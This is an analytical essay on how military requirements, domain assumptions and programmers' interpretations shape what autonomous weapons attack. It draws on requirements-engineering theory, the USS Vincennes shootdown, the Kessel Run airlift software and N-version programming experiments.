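# How requirements and programmers' foresight limit what autonomous weapons do in combat

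## What an autonomous weapon is and when its behaviour is decided

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, entered service in 1980. It can detect, track and fire with no input from the crew during an engagement (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Other autonomous weapons shield tanks from projectiles or circle over an area and dive on radar stations. What each weapon attacks depends on criteria that people fixed before launch, often years earlier and far from any battlefield. If those people did not foresee a situation in which the criteria would apply, the weapon may attack the wrong thing or fail to attack the right one.

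### Three definitions

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets the department's policy on these weapons. Its January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ..." (reproduced in Lundgren and Wood, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). A system whose operator can override it still counts if it needs no operator input to attack.

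In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the Geneva Conventions, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC calls selecting and attacking "critical functions", and selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) covered 154 systems with some autonomy in targeting and found that 49 were autonomous weapons by this definition.

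The newest wording comes from a group of government experts who meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the group, whose talks will continue until 2028, agreed on a text about lethal systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The word "capable" is important because, according to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair put on record that what a weapon can do, not its designers' purpose, determines whether it falls under the text.

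Under all three definitions, a person activates the weapon, and from then on nobody has to approve individual targets. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, when, or where, and the ICRC treats this uncertainty as the source of the risk to civilians. None of the definitions requires artificial intelligence, so even a crude device can be highly autonomous in its targeting.

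The scope of the definition is still disputed. Lundgren and Wood point out that the US and ICRC wording also covers landmines and some decades-old missiles, and they think it is too broad for most purposes. Sari would exclude mines because a mine only reacts to whatever touches or approaches it and does not select among possible targets. Some governments have used much narrower definitions. In 2017, the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no such weapons and wanted none. It has since softened the definition. The broad definition is more useful for examining foresight, since people have to fix criteria in advance for a simple radar seeker just as they do for a sophisticated drone.

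### Who picks the target

The operator of a remotely controlled weapon watches a video feed, picks the target and orders the strike. Most armed drones in the news work this way. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) describes AI-assisted drones used to hunt civilians in Ukraine, but people still steer those drones from a distance.

A second arrangement automates only the last stage. A person chooses a target and fires, and the weapon guides itself to the target. Directive 3000.09 classes this as semi-autonomous, however sophisticated the guidance, because a person selected the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives "fire and forget" missiles as the usual example.

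An autonomous weapon receives a category of targets and an area, and finds members of the category itself. In an example given by the chair of the Geneva group, the group's text covers a weapon if the attackers have named only a class of targets and the system works out which objects belong to it, but not if they have picked out one particular enemy formation for the weapon to attack.

The same missile can fall on either side of that line, depending on how its crew sets it up. The American HARM missile homes in on radar emissions, and crews normally fire it at a single radar they have already identified. Sari observes that if the crew widens the release settings of such a weapon, so that its seeker may lock on to any radar of a given class within a search area, the missile starts to do some of the selecting.

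Outsiders often cannot find out how a crew set up an autonomous weapon. A UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020 had a true "fire, forget and find" capability, and commentators have cited the case since. Sari argues that the panel's account, even if taken at face value, does not show that the drones carried out the whole process of choosing a target.

Analysts cited in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* say that Russia has used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and the United States has used them in Iran, though not yet widely. A News cautions that public information does not always establish how much people were involved in an individual attack.

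Decision-support systems, by contrast, sift intelligence and propose targets, and at least one person decides before anyone fires. Bad software of this kind can still lead people to approve a wrong strike.

### The target profile

A target profile is the set of sensed features that make a weapon treat something as a target. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area until it finds something to attack, has one of the simplest profiles. Its crew launches it into a predefined zone, where it listens for radar emissions, compares each one with a stored library of hostile signatures, and attacks the source of any signal that matches, without anyone confirming the match. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, staff check whether a target is lawful before they approve it, and the attacking unit then makes sure it has found the right object. Sari explains that with the Harpy, the match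 has to serve as validation and approval.

A radar signature consists only of measurable quantities, such as the frequency of the signal and the spacing of its pulses. A radar beside a hospital sends out the same signal as a radar in an empty field, and a munition that senses only the signal cannot tell the two apart.

Radars are still an easy case. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) groups them with tanks and warships as military objectives by nature, so they are very likely to remain lawful targets when the weapon arrives. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops, but it will still match the same target profile after they leave and it returns to its ordinary route. The ICRC wants states to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and to ban target profiles that represent people. A soldier who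 is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and the visible difference may be as small as a gesture.

### Rules and examples

Engineers can write a profile as rules, such as "attack if the frequency lies in this band, the pulses come at this interval and the source lies within these coordinates". Anyone with access to the code can read the conditions and work out whether a given signal will trigger an attack. Most autonomous weapons in service when the ICRC surveyed them in 2019 ran on simple software of this sort.

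Rules are of little use when nobody can write down the condition. For example, it is hard to specify in terms of pixels what a tank looks like from above, in half shade, under a net. Developers instead collect training data, labelled examples of tanks and other things, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers agree with the labels. The developers choose the examples, but nobody writes the resulting criterion. The model picks up whatever regularity separates the tanks from the other things in the examples, which may not be the one the developers had in mind.

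The ICRC distinguishes between predicting the process by which a system works and predicting the outcome. The outcome of using an autonomous weapon is never fully predictable, because the weapon's surroundings trigger the attack. Machine learning can make the process less predictable too.

A learned criterion need not keep changing after delivery. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that kept changing its own program in the field almost certainly could not undergo the testing that lawful use requires. If developers freeze the model before delivery, its criteria, like written rules, are already set when the weapon is used.

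### The chain of decisions

An invented history of a Harpy-like munition shows the order of the decisions. An air force has a military need because enemy air defences keep its aircraft out of a region. Officials turn this need into a requirement, a written statement of what the system must achieve in the world. Here, it must destroy the enemy's air-defence radars in a designated area. Engineers then write a specification, a description of how the system must respond to its inputs to meet the requirement. In this case, the munition must dive at the source of any signal that matches the library and comes from inside the area.

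The specification meets the requirement only if nobody except the enemy sends such signals from that area. Engineers call this a domain assumption, and the munition cannot check it.

Programmers write code or train a model to meet the specification. Before the mission, staff load the signature library, the boundaries of the search area and the time limit. An operator launches the munition, which later senses a signal and attacks. The intervals in the table are rough and vary widely between programmes.

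| Link | Who decides | How long before the attack | What people can still change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military need | Defence ministry and armed forces | Years, sometimes decades | The whole concept, at the cost of a new programme or a redesign |
| Requirement | Procurement officials and military users | Years | The wording, usually by renegotiating the contract |
| Specification | Engineers, with the buyer's agreement | Months to years | The prescribed responses, followed by new code and new tests |
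| Code or trained model | Programmers, and whoever chooses and labels the training data | Months to years, less for an update | The software, by an update or retraining between missions |
| Mission settings | Commander and operators | Days to minutes | Any option the designers provided, until launch |
| Launch | Commander or operator | Hours to seconds | Recall or override, if the weapon allows it and time remains |
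| Engagement | Nobody at that moment; the software applies earlier decisions | None | Nothing |

People late in the chain can choose only among the options that people earlier in the chain gave them. A commander can delete a type of radar from the munition's target library or shrink the search area, but she cannot make the munition look for a hospital if its designers gave it no sensor that could find one. This is why procurement matters so much. A SIPRI briefing note on the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, places in the procurement phase the requirements for how people and machine will interact, the legal review, and the checks that the system works as it should.

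Mission settings do affect what an autonomous weapon does, within limits. The ICRC found that users of existing weapons mostly switched on the autonomous modes for short periods, against objects and vehicles, in places with few civilians, such as the open sea. These restrictions make the consequences easier to predict because they reduce the number of situations that the designers had to foresee.

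After launch, much depends on human supervision. Boulanin (2016), in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, sets out the usual terms. A human "in the loop" must act before the system can complete its task, a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and a human "out of the loop" cannot intervene. According to the ICRC, intervening requires an understanding of the situation, enough time, and a working link or control. When a missile is seconds away from a ship, time is the first of these to run out. The ICRC also warns that operators tend to trust the machine too much even when all three conditions are met.

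### What the law asks of an attack

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, places duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks. The rule of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions in attack requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful and to avoid or at least reduce harm to civilians.

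These duties are hard to apply when the last human decision may come before anyone knows what the target is. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator must complete the verification before launch. Sari disagrees. He argues that the duty concerns the actual object under attack and continues after activation, because there is nothing specific to verify until the weapon has found that object. The judgement about proportionality also has to wait, since it presupposes a verified target.

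Sari's reading fits a weapon like the Harpy better, because its crew knows only the category of target at launch. But it also means that if nobody supervises the weapon after launch, verification depends entirely on checks that engineers and mission staff built in beforehand, for a situation they had to imagine.

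## How a military need becomes a written specification

The engineers who build such checks work from a written specification. The specification relies on assumptions about the place where the weapon will operate, and those assumptions are often not written down.

### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

The standard account of how a requirement (R), a specification (S) and a domain assumption (K) fit together comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of definitions for students, explains the difference by grammatical mood: R and S express wishes, while K states a fact, or what somebody takes for one. The work is sound if

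K, S ⊢ R

which means that K and S together entail R. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, is strict about the word "entail". An engineer must be able to deduce R from K and S with no further knowledge of the world. On this view, as *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) sums it up, requirements work is complete once someone has found a suitable K and S, and the rest is largely a technical matter. Zave has written that where requirements are concerned, the environment is "the only thing".

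The specification, S, may mention only events in which the machine takes part. In Jackson's example, a lift controller can switch the motor on and read the floor sensors, but it cannot detect that a particular passenger has walked out. If the customer wants the lift to cancel the request of anyone who gets out early, no program can do this with ordinary lift equipment, so somebody has to change the equipment. Similarly, a munition that senses only radar signals cannot detect a hospital, so no program can make it respond to one.

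A specification consists of two forms of instruction: whenever condition c is true, cause event e within a set time; and whenever c is true, do not permit e. The machine must be able to evaluate c from its own inputs. A programmer can therefore write the code without knowing anything about the battlefield or even about the requirement, R. But a programmer can also do flawless work and have no way of noticing that K, the set of assumptions about the battlefield, is false.

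Jackson therefore separates programming errors from disasters in which the software satisfies its specification. Leveson (2013, *An Introduction to System Safety*) thinks most software-related accidents are of the second kind. She cites NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost because of how its landing-leg sensors interacted with the logic that shut down the descent engines, even though every component worked as specified. She concludes that making software more reliable at meeting its requirements does little for safety.

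A false assumption in K can be mundane. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in the rain. Its braking logic may have relied on the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving along the runway. On a wet runway, the aircraft can slide on a film of water without its wheels turning.

### Changing one assumption

Take the Harpy-like munition again, with these three statements:

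- R: strike only enemy air-defence radars.
- S: attack any emission that matches the library, inside this box, for two hours, and attack nothing else.
- K: nothing else in the box emits a match.

R follows from K and S. By S, any object the munition attacks sent out a matching signal from inside the box during the two hours. By K, only enemy air-defence radars do so. The object must therefore be an enemy air-defence radar, as R requires. This argument covers every attack the munition will ever make, without anyone having to look at a target, but it fails if K is false.

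| What happens in the box | Is K true? | What the munition does | Is R met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only enemy air-defence radars transmit | Yes | Attacks an enemy radar | Yes |
| An allied unit brings in a radar of the same model | No | May attack the allies | No |
| A civilian radar's signal happens to fall within the tolerance of a library entry | No | May attack the civilian radar | No |
| The enemy sets up a cheap transmitter that copies the signal | No | May attack the transmitter, and whatever it stands on | No |
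| Friendly troops capture a radar an hour after launch and leave it running | At launch, but not an hour later | May attack its new owners | No |
| An enemy radar transmits from beside a hospital | Yes | Attacks the radar | Yes, though patients may die |

The code satisfies S in every row, so the munition would pass every bench test that fed it signals and compared its responses with S.

The hospital case differs from the others because K is true and R is met. The officials who wrote R didn't account for what may stand near a radar, and engineers won't discover the omission by working on S or K, since they judge both by R. R has another gap, because a munition that never attacks anything satisfies "strike only". A buyer who also wants the radars destroyed must further assume that enemy crews will keep transmitting while the munition is overhead.

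Some assumptions are safer than others. Van Lamsweerde separates laws of nature, which always hold, from hypotheses about conditions and expectations about what people will do. "No allied radar enters the box" is an expectation, and a commander can help make it true by giving an order. "No civilian radar resembles the library entries" is a hypothesis that someone could check with a survey. The assumption that the enemy will not copy the signal is much less safe, because the enemy gains by making it false.

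He also describes a systematic way to question assumptions. The engineer supposes that an assumption is false, asks what could cause that, and keeps tracing causes until experts can judge how likely each one is. His example is a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver then wants to drive off. Using this method, the engineer finds that the air conditioning can also speed up the engine on a hot day.

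Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) automated part of this search in *From Failure to Alignment*. They put an automatic braking system into a driving simulator and had a program vary the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The car failed to brake properly for some small children, for some people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. After such a failure, engineers can change the machine, rewrite the requirement, or state that the system is not for use in those conditions. For the munition, that would mean an extra sensor, a less demanding R, or a smaller box and a shorter time limit.

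The search covers only the kinds of variation that somebody thought to list, so the program will not try a captured radar if nobody lists captured radars. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that the search finds every failure.

### Why "reasonable behaviour" is hard to write down

It is hard to close these gaps with a general clause telling the weapon to behave reasonably in odd situations. People expect this of a human commander without spelling it out, but according to Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, what is obviously reasonable to a person in a given situation is very difficult to formulate as requirements for a machine. Engineers have mostly written requirements for narrow settings. A machine in the open meets bystanders and unfamiliar circumstances, some of which no designer anticipated. Whether it acts legally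 then comes to depend on its own decisions, so somebody has to turn "act legally" into rules about inputs and outputs.

Military needs are hard to specify partly because they are expressed in ordinary words. Jackson points out that a computer instruction has an exact meaning, whereas terms for things in the world have borderline cases even when everyone agrees on the definition, and almost any general statement about the world has exceptions. "Surrendering" is one such term. A specification needs a condition that can be checked with sensors, but a raised arm could be a surrender, a wave or the start of a throw.

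Reasonable people sometimes break rules. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, gave the example of a car that briefly drives on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. They also reported that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications that software tools could check. Better translation would solve only part of the problem, since most of the standards they surveyed contained little about autonomy or uncertainty.

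CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy, has tried to turn ethical principles for autonomous weapons into contractual obligations that someone can measure and test. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), its study, lists 565 questions about risk, in 13 groups, drawn from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of these weapons. Procurement staff can reword each question as a "shall statement", the form that binds a contractor.

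This should help, mainly because it raises the questions while changes are still easy to make. But a requirement such as "the system shall identify protected persons" is still about the world. Before anyone can test it, an engineer has to decide which sensed features count as identifying a protected person, and that decision needs its own domain knowledge (K).

### The waterfall model

The people who will use a weapon are usually the best placed to notice a false assumption about its environment (K). In the waterfall model, the traditional way of developing military software, a project moves in order from requirements through design, coding and testing to delivery. Operators give most of their feedback near the end, when the basic design is hard to change.

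Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that this sequence makes accidents more likely. Displays and controls are poorly designed because nobody who would use them in combat helped to design them. Developers overlook hazards that depend on how crews operate a system. At Dhahran in 1991, for instance, soldiers kept a Patriot air-defence computer running for longer than specialists had thought likely. When operators report a hazard during testing, it often goes unfixed because a redesign would cost too much. Ding thinks the sequence survives partly because established contractors profit from it and senior officials are used to it. Some Pentagon project managers defend it by arguing that strict requirements make systems safer, and Ding accepts that a fixed sequence may suit hardware, whose faults are easier to predict.

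Ding also cites an estimate that concept development accounts for 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions. Leveson gives the same figure for concept development, requirements definition and architectural design combined. One of Ding's references for the figure is a 1984 report on buying aircraft, so it is an old figure to apply to modern software. The figure is good support for the claim that early choices matter a great deal, but because it measures decisions, it does not show what share of accidents better requirements would prevent.

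Ding's theory competes with two older ones. Normal accidents theory holds that disasters are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts are so tightly linked that a small fault spreads before anyone can stop it. High reliability theory holds that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they have experienced operators, respect expertise and habitually learn from failure. Ding argues that scholars who apply these theories to military software start their analysis too late, when the armed forces take delivery and contractors and procurement officials have already made the main safety decisions.

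To test this, Ding examined three accidents that other analysts had often blamed on complex software or poor training: the USS Vincennes' destruction of an airliner in 1988, the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003, and the destroyer USS John S. McCain's collision with a tanker in 2017. He added one success, the software behind the 2021 airlift from Kabul. Crews or planners were in charge in all four cases. Ding looked mainly for known faults that arose in development, had not made the system more complex, and could not have been fixed by training, because only his theory predicts such faults. He also looked for signs that bad development had caused the complexity or the overburdened operators that other analysts blame. His sources include declassified documents and interviews with contractors and officials.

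The USS John S. McCain collision fits this account well. The ship's new navigation system replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens. This went against the design principles of the Navy's own human-factors specialists, whom nobody had consulted. After the collision killed ten sailors, the Navy surveyed its crews and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. It could presumably have learned this before announcing the contract in 2008. The crew were also exhausted and poorly trained on the system, as one would expect from the rival theories.

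The study's weak point is its choice of cases. Ding does not examine systems that were built under the waterfall model and never had a serious accident. Most American military software was built under that model, so most accidents would involve such software whether or not the model caused them. All four cases are also American, which Ding attributes to his access to archives and interviewees. The study's detail about who asked for what, and when, is persuasive, and it is fullest for the Vincennes.

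### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports of attacks by Iranian speedboats on merchant ships. Its radar operators mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter. Aegis, the ship's combat system, automated much of the tracking and classifying of aircraft, but the crew made the decision to fire, about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. Two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

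Aegis data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, or in which direction, so an operator had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the change in his head, on a scratch pad or with a calculator.

Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had pressed for such an indicator in the mid-1970s. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, and he told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. RCA's managers had reasonable objections: the display had little room, more figures might overload the operators, and the width of the radar's vertical beam could make the calculation inaccurate. Jaffe's supervisor also argued that the Navy had never asked for it.

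The Navy had little opportunity to ask questions about the software specification. By Jaffe's account, RCA wrote it, sent it off for review, and then got one meeting of a few hours. The officers who advised RCA were senior project managers who had no experience operating the kind of system RCA was specifying.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement (R) was that the crew could tell an attacker from an airliner in time. The specification (S) was that the screen would show each aircraft's current altitude. The assumed domain knowledge (K) was that operators in the middle of a fight would compare successive readings correctly. Aegis met its specification, but the operators did not compare the readings correctly that morning.

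Another assumption may also have failed. Aegis gives every aircraft a track number, and the airliner's was 4474. According to a reconstruction by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer, the system may have automatically switched the airliner to 4131, a number entered by another American ship, the USS Sides. The Vincennes' crew received no alert about the change. When they asked about 4474 moments later, that number belonged to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. This would explain why several people reported a descent, though operators may instead have mistaken the falling range for a falling altitude. Some writers call the number change a freak occurrence, which would fit normal accidents theory. Ding replies that the designers should have addressed the risk of reassigning numbers automatically, at least by building in a warning.

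The official investigation instead attributed the disaster mainly to human error under stress, finding that Aegis had supplied accurate data. In the investigators' view, the crew expected an attack and unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Other facts support this explanation. The captain had lost time by aggressively pursuing the gunboats, and one officer with a central role in the engagement was reportedly uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen. The political scientist Scott Sagan adds that permissive rules of engagement helped make the shootdown possible.

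Later studies explain the error more by information overload and awkward displays than by collective bias. Ding observes that the 153-page official report mentions the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. This shows that the investigators did not look at the design process, but we can't tell from it what they would have found. Jaffe was recalling a dispute that his side had lost almost half a century earlier. Nobody can know whether a crew that expected an F-14 would have believed an indicator, but it would have displayed the fact that they got wrong. The missing indicator probably made the error more likely, and the crew and their commanders remain responsible for acting on that error.

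An autonomous weapon would have no operator to misread the screen. But if the decision depended on whether the aircraft was climbing, somebody would have had to write that check into the specification (S) years earlier, and a few hours of review would have been the main chance to notice if it was missing.

### Whether rapid revision helps

Ding contrasts this with Kessel Run, a US Air Force organisation that writes its own software and revises it in short cycles with its users. In August 2021 its planning tool scheduled flights for the Kabul evacuation, in which American forces and their allies flew out more than 120,000 people in 17 days. There were more flights than the designers had allowed for, and the tool began to fail intermittently. Within 12 hours the team had made several fixes, while liaison officers passed on what the planners needed. Kessel Run replaced a project that Lockheed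 Martin had won in 2006. That project still had little contact with users a decade after officials finalised its requirements.

An assumption about the number of flights turned out false, and the team repaired S within a day. Ding cautions that this was one mission, and that the worst likely outcome was an aircraft taking off without refuelling support and having to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. He doubts the method suits nuclear command and control.

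Mistakes are harder to discover and correct in a weapon than in a planning tool. The planners in Kabul saw the failure as it happened and could describe it, but a munition that dives on the wrong radar destroys itself, and its owners may learn of the mistake weeks later or never. New code cannot add a sensor, and an update comes too late for a munition that has already struck. Rapid revision shortens the time between discovering a false assumption and correcting the specification, which is very valuable when an enemy changes its signals every month. However, early requirements still limit the weapon, and the failure that reveals a false assumption may kill people.

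In March 2025 the Pentagon made the Software Acquisition Pathway its preferred way to acquire software for both weapons and business systems. The pathway is built around frequent releases and regular contact with users. In August 2025 the Pentagon ordered the end of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, under which a council of senior officers had approved the services' requirements since 2003. The services now approve most of their own requirements, and the council concentrates on ranking the military problems they share.

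These orders changed who approves a requirement and how quickly a programme can revise it, but practice may not change with them. Ding, writing before the reform, cited a Software Engineering Institute assessment that found the Pentagon praised rapid development far more than it used it. If practice does change, a service that learns of a false assumption can correct its requirement without going back to the joint council. But fewer officers outside the programme will question the requirement, so a false assumption, such as one about whose radars are in the area, may go unnoticed.

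## How engineers interpret what a requirement leaves open

Even if every assumption about the battlefield is true, an engineer still has a lot to decide. Suppose a drone is required to "engage hostile vehicles". The officer who wrote that requirement probably had a clear case in mind, such as a column of enemy armour on a road. But the program has to handle every input the drone's sensors can produce, including those that look nothing like what the officer pictured. The table lists some of the open questions, each with two answers that a competent engineer could defend.

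| Open question | One engineer's program | Another engineer's program |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a vehicle hostile? | It looks like an enemy model | It looks like an enemy model and has moved or fired in the past hour |
| How closely must it match? | A score of at least 0.7 out of 1 | A score of at least 0.9 |
| What if smoke hides half of it? | Score the visible half | Leave it alone |
| What if the latest list of friendly vehicles has not arrived? | Use whatever list is in memory | Hold fire until a new list arrives |
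| What if one rule says to attack anything that fires, another protects clinics, and a vehicle fires from beside a clinic? | Apply whichever rule comes first in the code | Always apply the prohibition |
| What if the vehicle is already burning? | Attack again, because it still matches | Attack each vehicle only once |

An engineer may settle some of the questions a requirement leaves open without noticing. When data are missing, the program still does something, even if nobody chose what. It may, for example, use an old value that a variable still holds. In *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues list 16 questions that help expose such accidental choices. These include whether the specification gives a response to out-of-range values for every input, how long the software should wait for an input that doesn't come, and when data become too old to act on. The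 questions are useful for finding gaps in timing and data handling, but they don't define which vehicles are hostile.

### Automating a speed limit

Speeding looks like an easy rule to turn into code, because a program only has to compare the car's speed with the limit. The driver's reasons make no difference to guilt because speeding is a strict-liability offence, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre explains on its practical ethics blog.

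Lisa Shay and three colleagues tested this with 52 computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and presented the results in 2013 as *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*. The students had two weeks to write a program that issued speeding tickets, using speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a realistic set of speed limits. One group had to enforce the letter of the law, another had to enforce its intent, and a third worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

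Students who wrote programs to issue speeding tickets all had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit, yet their programs issued different numbers of tickets, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). Some students, especially in the letter-of-the-law group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes the paper on one cause. The car's computer recorded speed continuously, so the programmers had to decide whether each reading over the limit was a separate offence or whether a run of them counted as one. In an invented example, a driver does 58 miles per hour in a 55 zone for ten minutes, and the computer takes a reading every second. The program issues 600 tickets if it treats every reading as an offence, or one if it treats the whole stretch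 as a single offence. If the programmer allows a tolerance of five miles per hour, as many police officers do, the driver gets no ticket.

Part of the variation came from giving the groups different instructions, so only the differences within a group show how far people diverge when they read the same text. The students were also doing a class assignment, with no official to answer their questions. But "hostile" is much vaguer than a speed limit, which is about as precise as a rule can be.

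The experimenters later explained the excess of tickets in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015). They argue that legislators write laws on the unstated assumption that enforcers will use discretion and show some leniency. A program that enforces only the words of the law leaves out that discretion. Rules of engagement, a military's orders on when its members may use force, also rely on judgement and pose the same problem for anyone who writes them as code.

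When the experimenters asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The other said yes, on the condition that she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

Buyers of a critical system could try to protect themselves from one engineer's mistakes by using N-version programming. Separate teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. The method depends on the versions failing independently. If three programs do, and each fails on one input in a thousand, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

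Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption on a problem from an aerospace company. The program, for a hypothetical missile-defence system, read up to 100 simulated radar echoes, checked 15 geometrical conditions, and decided whether to unlock the launch of an interceptor. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version without discussing it with the others.

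The specification was unusually good because Knight and Leveson had rewritten it to remove ambiguities exposed by an earlier experiment. For example, it stated that the launch button stays locked unless all the relevant conditions are met. They also gave every programmer the same function for comparing decimal numbers, because small rounding differences in the earlier experiment had made correct programs appear to disagree. The programmers still had questions, which the experimenters answered by email. When an answer revealed a general flaw in the specification, they sent it to all the programmers.

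Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experimenters accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two inputs, eight of the 27 failed at once.

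Voting helps much less when programs fail on the same inputs. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a group of three lost its majority on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at that average rate, a group of three would have lost its majority on only one or two inputs in a million.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles. This is true in pure mathematics but not always on a computer that rounds numbers. More than one programmer also forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of 0 or of 180 degrees, and tested for only one of them. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of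 them.

Knight and Leveson suspected that people working separately go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. They did not think that any of the shared faults came from ambiguity or omissions in the specification, and clearer wording would not have helped the students who overlooked the second angle. When a weapon is being developed, a second team or an outside reviewer may therefore overlook the same problems as the original engineer.

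### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the study. They objected that it measured a "casual programming process" in a classroom, with too little testing and too small a problem. In their own experiment with six programs in six languages, they had removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults that Knight and Leveson reported.

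In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures coincided. Programs can fail on the same input because of quite different faults. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, so the six programs had nearly the same design. The UCLA team had reported that programmers generally followed the specification's diagrams from top to bottom.

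One of the critics, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system fails only when its programs agree on a wrong answer, not when they disagree and produce no result. Knight and Leveson replied that, by this definition, a program could be made as reliable as anyone wanted by having it abort every time. Which view makes sense depends on whether doing nothing counts as a failure under the requirement. If a missile-defence system does nothing, the ship may be lost, but doing nothing may be the best outcome for a drone over a busy road.

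Knight and Leveson had the stronger case that separately written programs do not fail independently. A later NASA-sponsored experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities, and its team, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected independence. The critics may still be right that a stricter process reduces shared faults, but nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment when Knight and Leveson replied. All these studies used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other problems.

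The dispute also shows a drawback of longer specifications. They leave engineers less to interpret, but any mistake in them goes into every program written from them.

N-version programming used to be mostly limited to safety-critical systems because it was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. If the same model writes every version, there is even less reason to assume their mistakes will be independent.

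### Misunderstandings in spacecraft software

Students' exercises can't show how often professionals misread requirements, and accident reports provide only limited evidence. Leveson found that several official reports on spacecraft accidents implicated the software but never investigated its development.

In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory studied errors that engineers had found while testing the software of two planetary probes, Voyager and Galileo. She classed 87 of Voyager's errors and 122 of Galileo's as safety-related. For each error, she identified the fault in the program, the human mistake that led to it, and the weakness in the development process that had made the mistake more likely.

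In about half of the safety-related faults, 52 percent on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo, the software did something other than what the requirements specified. Others were omissions, often of a check that an input was reasonable. Wrong values in a condition or limit were especially dangerous, since 73 percent of these faults were safety-related. This finding is directly relevant to autonomous weapons because a target profile consists largely of conditions and limits, although the percentage would probably differ.

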